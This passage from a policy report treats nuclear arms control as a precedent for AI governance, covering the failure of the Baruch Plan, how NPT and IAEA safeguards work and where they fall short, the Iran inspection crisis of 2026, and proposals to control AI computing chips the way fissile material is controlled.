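| American bombs | Given up last, no date | Given up last, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
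| Punishment | Left open | Fixed penalties, no veto | Each country's own law, veto kept |

The United States was never going to disarm first on the basis of a promise. Historians think Soviet leaders knew this and made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Baruch concentrated on the veto, although it probably mattered little. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided.

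By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up on agreement and was negotiating mainly for public effect. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. The commission lingered until 1952.

### Which causes mattered most?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. Some causes mattered more than others.

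Domestic politics made a poor process worse. Byrnes had offended powerful members of Congress by leaving them out, and scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme. If Truman had sent Acheson to the UN instead of Baruch, the quarrel over the veto might have been avoided. But Acheson's report also let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage and set no date for it to stop making them.

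News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned public opinion against sharing anything, though historians disagree about how far it changed official policy. Spying also gave Moscow much of the information that the American plans offered as an early reward. By October 1945 the Soviets had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

Secrecy within the American government also made delay look safe, though this effect was less visible. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he did not disclose, so few people could challenge his figure. Bush and Szilard expected a much shorter monopoly, but security rules kept their views from spreading. Even military planners did not know how small the American stockpile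 was. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

Growing distrust over Poland, Germany and Iran made the order of concessions very hard to settle. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and its plants while the Americans kept their bombs. Wallace compared this to a card game in which Moscow had to show its only two cards before Washington decided whether to go on playing. Opening up would also have made the Soviet Union more vulnerable to attack. Several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb, but planners knew so little about the country that they struggled to choose targets. A survey would have helped them do so. This is a severe case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, where inspections that reassure one side expose the other to attack.

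Finally, Stalin wanted a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control after August 1945, when he fully committed to the Soviet project. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Papers from Stalin's files in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking agreement was possible or desirable. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says most of these papers date from the last three months of 1946, so they are weaker evidence about the year before, when positions were less fixed.

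Stalin's determination to get a bomb and the order in which the plan required concessions probably explain most of the failure. The two causes are hard to separate, because a leader who fears attack has good reason both to want a bomb and to keep inspectors out.

### Could any version have passed?

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced an agreement. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, Soviet acceptance of a junior role in the world, or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces. They also think that even a signed agreement might soon have broken down.

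That is a reasonable judgement, but the United States never offered the most promising terms, which were to stop making bombs while the survey of Soviet resources went ahead. This would have given the Soviet Union something in return at the first stage. It would also have been a risk for the United States, because checking the halt might have revealed how few bombs it had. Stalin would probably still have refused, but refusing would have done him more diplomatic harm.

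Later events give some support to the idea that equality between the United States and the Soviet Union would have helped. The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when each had a large arsenal. Congress then published *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study of the 1946 failure, hoping it would help negotiators in the next round.

### What AI researchers have learned from it

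Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful finding is that a shock can lead governments to take radical proposals seriously. Within a year of Hiroshima, the US government had formally proposed giving up its atomic monopoly to an international body. But Hiroshima came at the end of a catastrophic war, and everyone could see what the bomb did. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI may not produce such a visible disaster before governments have to act. Public support was also weaker than one would expect from the official plans. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.

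The practical lesson is to have a plan ready. Secrecy had prevented most serious work on international control until August 1945, and by mid-1946 the opportunity had passed. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest seeking support from officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued for an agreement with Moscow just before he retired, when he had little to lose.

Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that secrecy damages deliberation, and Groves's twenty-year forecast is good evidence of this. But openness would not have guaranteed a better estimate. In October 1947, about 60% of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity, the opposite error from Groves's. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that private talks sometimes help rivals cooperate, as with Richard Nixon's approach to China. Their evidence counts most strongly against letting one official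 control both the facts and the forecast.

Soviet spies obtained perhaps 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviets one or two years. Ord infers that key ideas would leak within about two months to two years even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, the main American bomb laboratory. Rivals would then be close behind, so he warns against putting off safety research.

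The conclusion about safety research is sound, but the claim about the lead has weaker historical support. Only the Soviets spied this successfully, and they had help from a wartime alliance and from committed communists in Britain and America. Ord concedes this and says he is guessing that spying will remain effective. More importantly, even with detailed designs, the Soviets needed four years after the first American test to produce a bomb, because they still had to obtain uranium and build the plants. By Ord's figures, the two main production sites took 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget and the Los Alamos laboratory only 4%. Similarly, a rival that stole AI algorithms would still need chips and a large training run. Stolen weights would be much worse, since the thief would have the finished model.

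All these lessons about control come from one case, because a country has offered to give up a monopoly on the bomb only once. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend studying how people reached their decisions and giving less weight to the final outcome. Ord has somewhat more cases to compare, because five powers tried to build the bomb during the war. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on AI and the Baruch Plan, suggests that targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The later nuclear regime fits that suggestion, but it took shape after both superpowers had the bomb, so its success does not show that limited measures would have worked in 1946.

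### The same problem with AI

A similar situation would arise if the country ahead in AI offered to share control and a rival expected to catch up. The leader would want to inspect the rival's chips and data centres before giving up anything important. The rival would see this as a demand to reveal its weaknesses and accept second place. Baruch's plan required inspections to begin before the United States gave up its bombs. The leader in AI could avoid repeating that sequence by limiting its own largest training runs while inspections of the rival began.

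For an agreement, both sides would also have to doubt that they would do better by waiting. In 1946 the Americans expected their monopoly to last for many years, while Stalin thought he could catch up or make up the difference with conventional forces. More accurate intelligence might have made Washington more eager to compromise, but it could also have made Stalin more confident.

Zaidi and Dafoe identify two reasons why an offer like Baruch's would be harder for the leader in AI to make. Private companies do most AI development, whereas the American government owned the bombs that Baruch was offering to give up. Also, a country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, but nobody has yet found a comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A government that expects to gain from every further advance has less reason to stop while it is ahead.

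## How does the nuclear non-proliferation regime work, and has it worked?

After the American plan of 1946 failed, governments gave up on putting nuclear plants under international ownership. They settled for a weaker arrangement, in which countries run their own nuclear industries under international inspection. President Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953, as part of Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared civil reactors with other countries. The agency opened in 1957. Eisenhower also wanted it to hold fissile material contributed by the nuclear powers, but it never filled that role as he had planned.

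In its early years the IAEA inspected only particular reactors and shipments, often because the supplying country insisted on it. The NPT later required most of its members to open all their civil nuclear material to inspection.

### The bargain, article by article

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as the successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) places their exclusive right to have nuclear weapons at the heart of the treaty. France and China did not join until 1992, even though they qualified. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and could do so only as countries without nuclear weapons unless the members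 amended the treaty.

Articles I and II contain the central promises. The five armed states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help another country make them, and the other members promise not to make or acquire them. But Article II does not forbid enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that produce fissile material, which also have civilian uses. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs, from under 1% in natural uranium to a few per cent for most reactors and about 90% for weapons. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

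Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their civil nuclear material. Members may export nuclear material, or equipment for making fissile material, to these countries only if safeguards will apply. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspections, but each has volunteered some facilities and can later withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan have separate agreements that cover only specified items (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

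In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Countries without nuclear weapons may therefore build enrichment plants under inspection, but the machines in those plants can later enrich the uranium further. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, points out in Asterisk (2023) that a country can meet all its obligations and still come very close to having a bomb.

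Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The IAEA can check every month whether a country without nuclear weapons is keeping its promise not to acquire them, while the armed states promise only to negotiate. This imbalance has long caused resentment.

Article X lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the members had to decide how long to extend it. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

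### What inspectors do

Safeguards begin with a declaration in which the government gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility and a list of the material inside. The government then reports every significant change. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran must provide accounting reports and design information, and give inspectors access to verify both.

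Inspectors then audit the material much as an accountant audits a warehouse. Operators measure what enters and leaves, and at intervals they close the books and take an inventory. *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, a set of MIT course slides, gives the formula for the difference, known as material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = beginning inventory + additions − ending inventory − removals

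Even when no nuclear material is missing, the measured amount rarely matches the recorded amount exactly, because scales drift, samples vary and some material sticks to pipes.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. After measuring a container, an inspector can seal it and doesn't need to measure it again while the seal is intact. Cameras watch storage pools and doors. The IAEA calls the purpose of these measures "continuity of knowledge", a phrase that GE Vernova quotes in a safeguards document for a reactor design. Inspectors return, sometimes at short notice, to examine the seals, review the recordings, count items and take samples.

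The IAEA bases the intensity of its inspections on how much material a bomb would need. It uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% of that isotope. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains, and differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. A bomb can contain less than a significant quantity, as the Nagasaki bomb did with about 6 kg of plutonium.

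Inspectors check nuclear material more often if someone could quickly turn it into a weapon. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

If inspectors find something wrong, the Director General reports it to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board can ask for explanations and more access. If the Board finds that the country has broken its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's statute requires it to tell the Security Council and the General Assembly, although the Board has wide discretion over when. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* stresses that sanctions do not follow automatically. The Council needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to impose them.

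### When the measurements are not good enough

Material accounting works best when inspectors can count separate items, such as fuel rods or sealed cylinders, and worst in plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan is designed to extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At that rate, a 1% measurement error on the annual balance would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An honest operator's books could easily be out by that much, so if 80 kg did go missing, the accounts alone could not show whether anyone had taken it.

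An alarm set at 80 kg would go off far too often at plants where no material had been diverted. According to *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, the usual threshold is three times the standard error. At this plant, that would be 240 kg, enough for thirty bombs by the IAEA's measure.

Balancing the plant's material accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. The plant handles about 670 kg in a month, so if the measurement error shrinks in proportion, it falls below 7 kg and the alarm threshold falls to 20 kg. An operator could still remove 10 kg a month, or 120 kg a year, without setting off the alarm. Inspectors could catch this by adding up the twelve monthly balances if the errors were random and mostly cancelled out, but errors from a single badly calibrated instrument would accumulate.

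Japan has had a milder version of this problem. *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Lyman, 1998) describes a fuel plant where about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up inside the equipment. Reducing this to less than 10 kg and modifying the machinery took several years and $100 million. The IAEA had trouble proving that Japan hadn't diverted any of the plutonium, though nobody has shown that it did.

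Critics have made this argument for decades. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* traces it to a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of MIT. Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* claims that someone could take tens of kilograms a year from Rokkasho undetected. Greenpeace was campaigning against the plant, but it also quotes the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, as finding that the IAEA had not shown it could safeguard large plants.

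Besides the accounts, cameras and radiation detectors guard against theft of plutonium, but they cover only the exits that inspectors know about. It has helped more that very few countries without nuclear weapons run plants like this, so the weakest part of the inspection system seldom matters. If such plants spread, better cameras would not make up for the added risk.

### How failures changed the rules

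In its early years the NPT had little force. Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence and notes that Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out of it. Most of the stronger rules came after a country had shown how to get around the old ones.

India did this in May 1974 by testing what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not signed the NPT, so it did not violate the treaty, but the test showed that exporters had been careless. That year a group of exporting countries published a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The main suppliers also began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. France took part although it was not yet in the NPT. The guidelines asked exporters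 to be especially cautious about enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the treaty lets any member seek.

The group has been less consistent about rewarding treaty membership. In 1992 it decided that countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states would have to open all their nuclear material to inspection before they could buy major items. In 2008, under heavy American pressure, it exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India has kept its weapons and now has access to much of the civil nuclear trade that Article IV offers treaty members.

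Iraq exposed a different weakness. It had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War UN teams found a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site where IAEA inspectors, following the rules, regularly checked declared material in other buildings. According to the MIT slides, countries without nuclear weapons had worried in the early 1970s that inspections would disrupt their industries or help foreign competitors, so they had limited inspectors mainly to a few "strategic points" in declared facilities. An institutional habit of not asking too many questions developed around these limits.

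Two of the IAEA's changes mattered most. First, it began asking countries to declare a new facility as soon as they decided to build it, whereas before they could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Then in 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a country reports much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. The country also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, so they can look for signs of undeclared activities as well as audit the declared ones. But the protocol is voluntary, and Robichaud counts about 140 countries where it is in force.

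North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. Inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites, North Korea refused and in March 1993 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

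That deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It claimed it had to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, or on how to treat a country that breaks the rules and then leaves.

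The Khan network evaded the export controls through private business. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company. In the 1970s he took home designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. He later sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His associates ordered parts from ordinary workshops and shipped them through trading hubs such as Dubai, so much of the business took place in countries that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not cover. Western intelligence services broke up the network in 2003 after following a shipment to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December. In 2004 the Security Council ordered all countries to adopt export controls and make it a crime to help private groups get nuclear weapons.

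Robichaud finds this history encouraging for AI because it shows that weak early rules can be strengthened, given enough warning. That seems right, but strengthening the inspection rules took 29 years, from the signing of the NPT to the Additional Protocol. They improved because failures such as Iraq's were obvious and did not become catastrophes.

### The forecasts that did not come true

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the five recognised nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Robichaud reports that nearly every classified or academic forecast made between 1949 and 1964 was that the bomb would inevitably spread.

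Kennedy had based his warning on a secret study from Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, who named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Only China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any. McNamara was eventually right about half his list, a better record than people usually credit to forecasts of that period. His more serious mistake was to expect many more countries to follow as costs fell.

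The failed forecasts do not prove that the treaty worked. Forecasters tended to assume that any country able to build the bomb would do so, so they may have overestimated how many governments wanted one. Their warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted by frightening the United States and the Soviet Union into cooperating.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* makes another common argument, that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the NPT and its safeguards, and adds that only North Korea has ever left the treaty. The record is impressive, but others often did the inspectors' job. War and special UN teams ended Iraq's programme, intelligence services exposed Libya's, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. North Korea extracted its first plutonium while it was still a member.

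### Measuring what the treaty did

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, tries to isolate the NPT's effect by comparing many countries over time, some of which had ratified the treaty and some of which had not. It finds that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for other differences between countries.

Comparing the treaty's members with non-members can overstate its effect, because countries choose whether to join. Suppose that ten countries out of a hundred want nuclear weapons. Five of them refuse to sign, and the other 95 countries join. If the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, all of the non-members but only about 5% of the members will pursue nuclear weapons, and the treaty will look extremely effective even though it did nothing.

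Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by using each country's record on other treaties to estimate how willing it was to join treaties in general. Comparing countries of similar willingness removes some of the bias, and they still found a link between membership and restraint. But a government that readily signs conventions on trade or the environment may also want a bomb, which its record on other treaties would not show.

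CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 quantitative studies with varying results and asks whether statistics can determine the treaty's effect. There are good reasons to doubt it. Very few countries remain outside the treaty to compare with its members, and export controls built around the NPT make it harder for them to build weapons too. Only about a dozen countries have built or seriously sought the bomb since 1970, so reclassifying two or three cases could change a result.

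Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is some evidence that the NPT reduced proliferation, but it cannot show by how much. The treaty could plausibly work in two ways. Inspections make a country's neighbours less afraid that it is secretly building nuclear weapons, and ratification can strengthen domestic opponents of a bomb.

### Other reasons for restraint

The two superpowers put heavy pressure on their allies not to build nuclear weapons. According to Robichaud, the United States repeated its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without them, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its alliance. When South Korea and Taiwan began working towards a bomb in the 1970s, the United States made them stop.

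McNamara's list fits this explanation quite well. Of the four countries on it that never built the bomb, Australia, Japan and West Germany were under American protection. None of the four that did build it had an American guarantee, and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union. The exception is Sweden, which was neutral but gave up its plans anyway. Britain and France don't fit the theory easily either, since both were American allies but still wanted their own bombs.

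Cost only partly explains why so few states have built nuclear weapons. A bomb programme was expensive and risky, but Pakistan and North Korea both completed one while poor. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said that his people would eat grass or leaves if they had to in order to get a bomb. Export controls and sanctions raise the cost enough to discourage a government that is only mildly interested, but they rarely stop one that believes its survival is at stake.

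Most governments were never very interested in having nuclear weapons. Robichaud thinks there are few nuclear powers mainly because the great majority of governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. He emphasizes the norm against having it, which grew out of horror at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The norm also helped keep neighbours from arming out of fear of each other. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a 1967 treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

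These causes and the NPT largely reinforce each other. A security guarantee makes it easier for a country to sign the treaty, and once it has signed, its protector can hold it to a clear rule. Sanctions work better when inspectors have documented a violation. The treaty probably mattered most for countries that were undecided about building nuclear weapons, and for those that would forgo them only if their neighbours did. It mattered much less for determined governments such as North Korea's. A similar AI treaty would lack much of this support without alliances and widespread revulsion against the technology.

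The regime did much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. Later cuts were large but came from separate arms treaties.

### The regime in late 2026

The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. President Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but President Trump declined, saying he wanted a new agreement that included China. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that the format for this agreement remained unspecified. By September, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, found that the United States had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for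 such agreements, but nobody disputes that New START has no successor.

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their eleventh review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was the third in a row to end without agreement on a final document. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four drafts but did not put the last one to a decision, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*.

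The immediate obstacle was a dispute over Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on keeping a passage that faulted Iran. Iran rejected the passage and objected to the removal of an earlier one condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament.

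A failed conference does not change anyone's legal duties. Earlier conferences also failed, and those were over narrower disputes. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying, and the United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. But the 2026 document would have required very little. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, says it would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and for decisions members had already made in 1995, 2000 and 2010. He concludes that governments still praise the treaty but do not follow through.

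Iran is the more serious test because it has involved every part of the safeguards system. The IAEA began investigating undeclared sites in 2018 and detected uranium traces there. On 12 June 2025, after years without a satisfactory explanation from Iran, the IAEA's Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law.

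Before the attacks, the IAEA knew a great deal about Iran's declared material. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and it had verified 432.9 kg of this. At that level of enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran would still have to enrich it further to reach weapons grade, but it has already done most of the enrichment work required.

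By June 2026 the IAEA could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Iran had agreed to a plan for resuming inspections in September 2025 and cancelled it ten weeks later. A second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power station, but none of the enrichment plants. They have had to monitor other sites through commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report, says the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site.

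According to the IAEA, 13 of Iran's declared facilities escaped the attacks of 2025, but of those the agency could visit only Bushehr's three reactor units in the months before its June 2026 report. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that the strikes have made safe access to the damaged plants materially impossible. This is a fair objection to some visits, but it does not explain why Iran also kept inspectors away from undamaged facilities.

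On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. It had put off this step three times in the fifteen months since its finding. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto Council action. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes such action as unlikely. After the Board's previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. The rules for reporting a violation have not changed since then, but the permanent members no longer agree on how to respond to one.

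The IAEA reported on 13 November that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The Director General suggested that inspectors return gradually, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On the same day, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iran's parliament was discussing leaving the treaty. Ten days later, the head of the parliament's security committee said that members had already drafted withdrawal bills and would pass one urgently if the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran would be the second country to leave, after North Korea, and like North Korea it would take with it fissile material that inspectors had been unable to account for.

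## Can computing chips be controlled as fissile material is?

Most people who want to control AI the way safeguards control fissile material have chosen computing chips as the equivalent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case at length and credits work from 2018 with raising the idea. Its 19 authors come from OpenAI, universities and research institutes.

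Proponents of chip controls compare chips with the other AI inputs a government could try to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and talent is hard to measure. But a government can count chips, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and large collections are hard to hide. Chips also matter a great deal to how well AI systems perform. The compute used to train notable systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, because developers found that more of it reliably produced better models.

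The largest training runs have probably now passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 30% of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 43,000 H100s running for 90 days. The chips would draw about 55 megawatts before cooling, and the run would cost around $520 million at the rental price Sastry and colleagues assume.

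### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced ones, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet light and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC uses them to make the chips that Nvidia and others design. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. A handful of firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need. Packaging companies join the memory to the processor, and the finished chips go into servers, most of them in large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of these data centres and rent out the capacity.

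Each step offers a point of control. Governments can license the export of lithography machines, which limits who can open a competing factory. They can make factories check whom a design is for, register each chip as it leaves, and license its export. They can also require data centres to report large clusters and identify the customers who rent them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing limits built into the chips themselves, such as a cap on operations or a licence that has to be renewed. The aim is a "pause button" for AI, though the paper acknowledges that much of this hardware is not ready.

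Chips look easier to control than nuclear technology if we count suppliers. Sastry and colleagues point out that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI.

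### How chips differ from plutonium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment. Chips carry out the training, so they resemble centrifuges more than uranium. A data centre resembles an enrichment plant, and the trained model is the enriched product. Nuclear inspectors monitor both the plant and the material that leaves it. An AI inspectorate might be able to monitor data centres, but trained models would be harder to track because they can be sent over a network.

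Chips are also harder to detect in transit, because they give off no radiation. A big data centre is visible from the air and needs a lot of power, but someone could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Even when a data centre is visible, its outside does not show what the chips are computing.

Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a government can restrict it without much harm to the economy. AI chips, however, mostly do civilian work. Much of that work is running finished models for customers, which accounted for between 60% and 90% of AI computing in company estimates collected by Sastry and colleagues. Sastry and colleagues therefore propose exempting consumer hardware and small clusters, and controlling only industrial-scale computing.

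The number of chips is already very large and growing fast. *Our latest work*, a publications list from the AI research group Epoch AI, put the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips at 70 million terabytes per second in March 2026, equivalent to about 15 million Nvidia H200 chips. Total bandwidth has been growing 4.1-fold a year.

This growth makes chips easier to control in one respect. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material from the 1950s is still usable in a bomb, whereas chips become outdated within a few years and eventually fail. If the stock quadruples each year, chips more than a year old provide only about a quarter of total capacity. A government that controlled new production would soon control most of the world's capacity, even if it never found the older chips. But the older chips might still be enough for a dangerous training run, and Barnett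 warns that a large enough hidden stock could undermine an agreement.

Unlike fissile material, chips also have substitutes. A developer without the best chips can use more of the weaker ones, which takes more power and engineering, or rent good ones abroad. China's Huawei also makes AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as still behind Nvidia's products but increasingly serviceable.

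### The excludable-inputs objection

AI Frontiers argues that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that a group of suppliers can reliably keep from everyone else. It accepts that chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips to China despite the controls. The lead of a few American, Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese firms is also temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. Better algorithms can make up for missing chips. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

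This contrast is partly overstated. AI Frontiers attributes nuclear control to finite raw materials found in only a few places, but uranium ore is fairly common, and General Groves's attempt to buy it up did not prevent a Soviet bomb. The ability to enrich uranium or make plutonium is scarce because the industrial processes are difficult. Advanced chips are scarce for the same reason, and Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

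Advocates of compute control also have a narrower aim than the objection assumes. They want to prevent the training of dangerous models, not keep every useful model out of everyone's hands. Barnett's plan would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres, and let people keep using existing models. If training a dangerous model took fifty thousand chips, smuggling a few thousand would not defeat the plan.

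How well this reply works depends on whether the figure stays at fifty thousand, and Sastry and colleagues concede that it won't. They expect controls on compute to affect when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, more than whether it does. AI Frontiers nearly agrees, granting that export controls give the controlling country time before competitors catch up.

### A threshold that keeps shrinking

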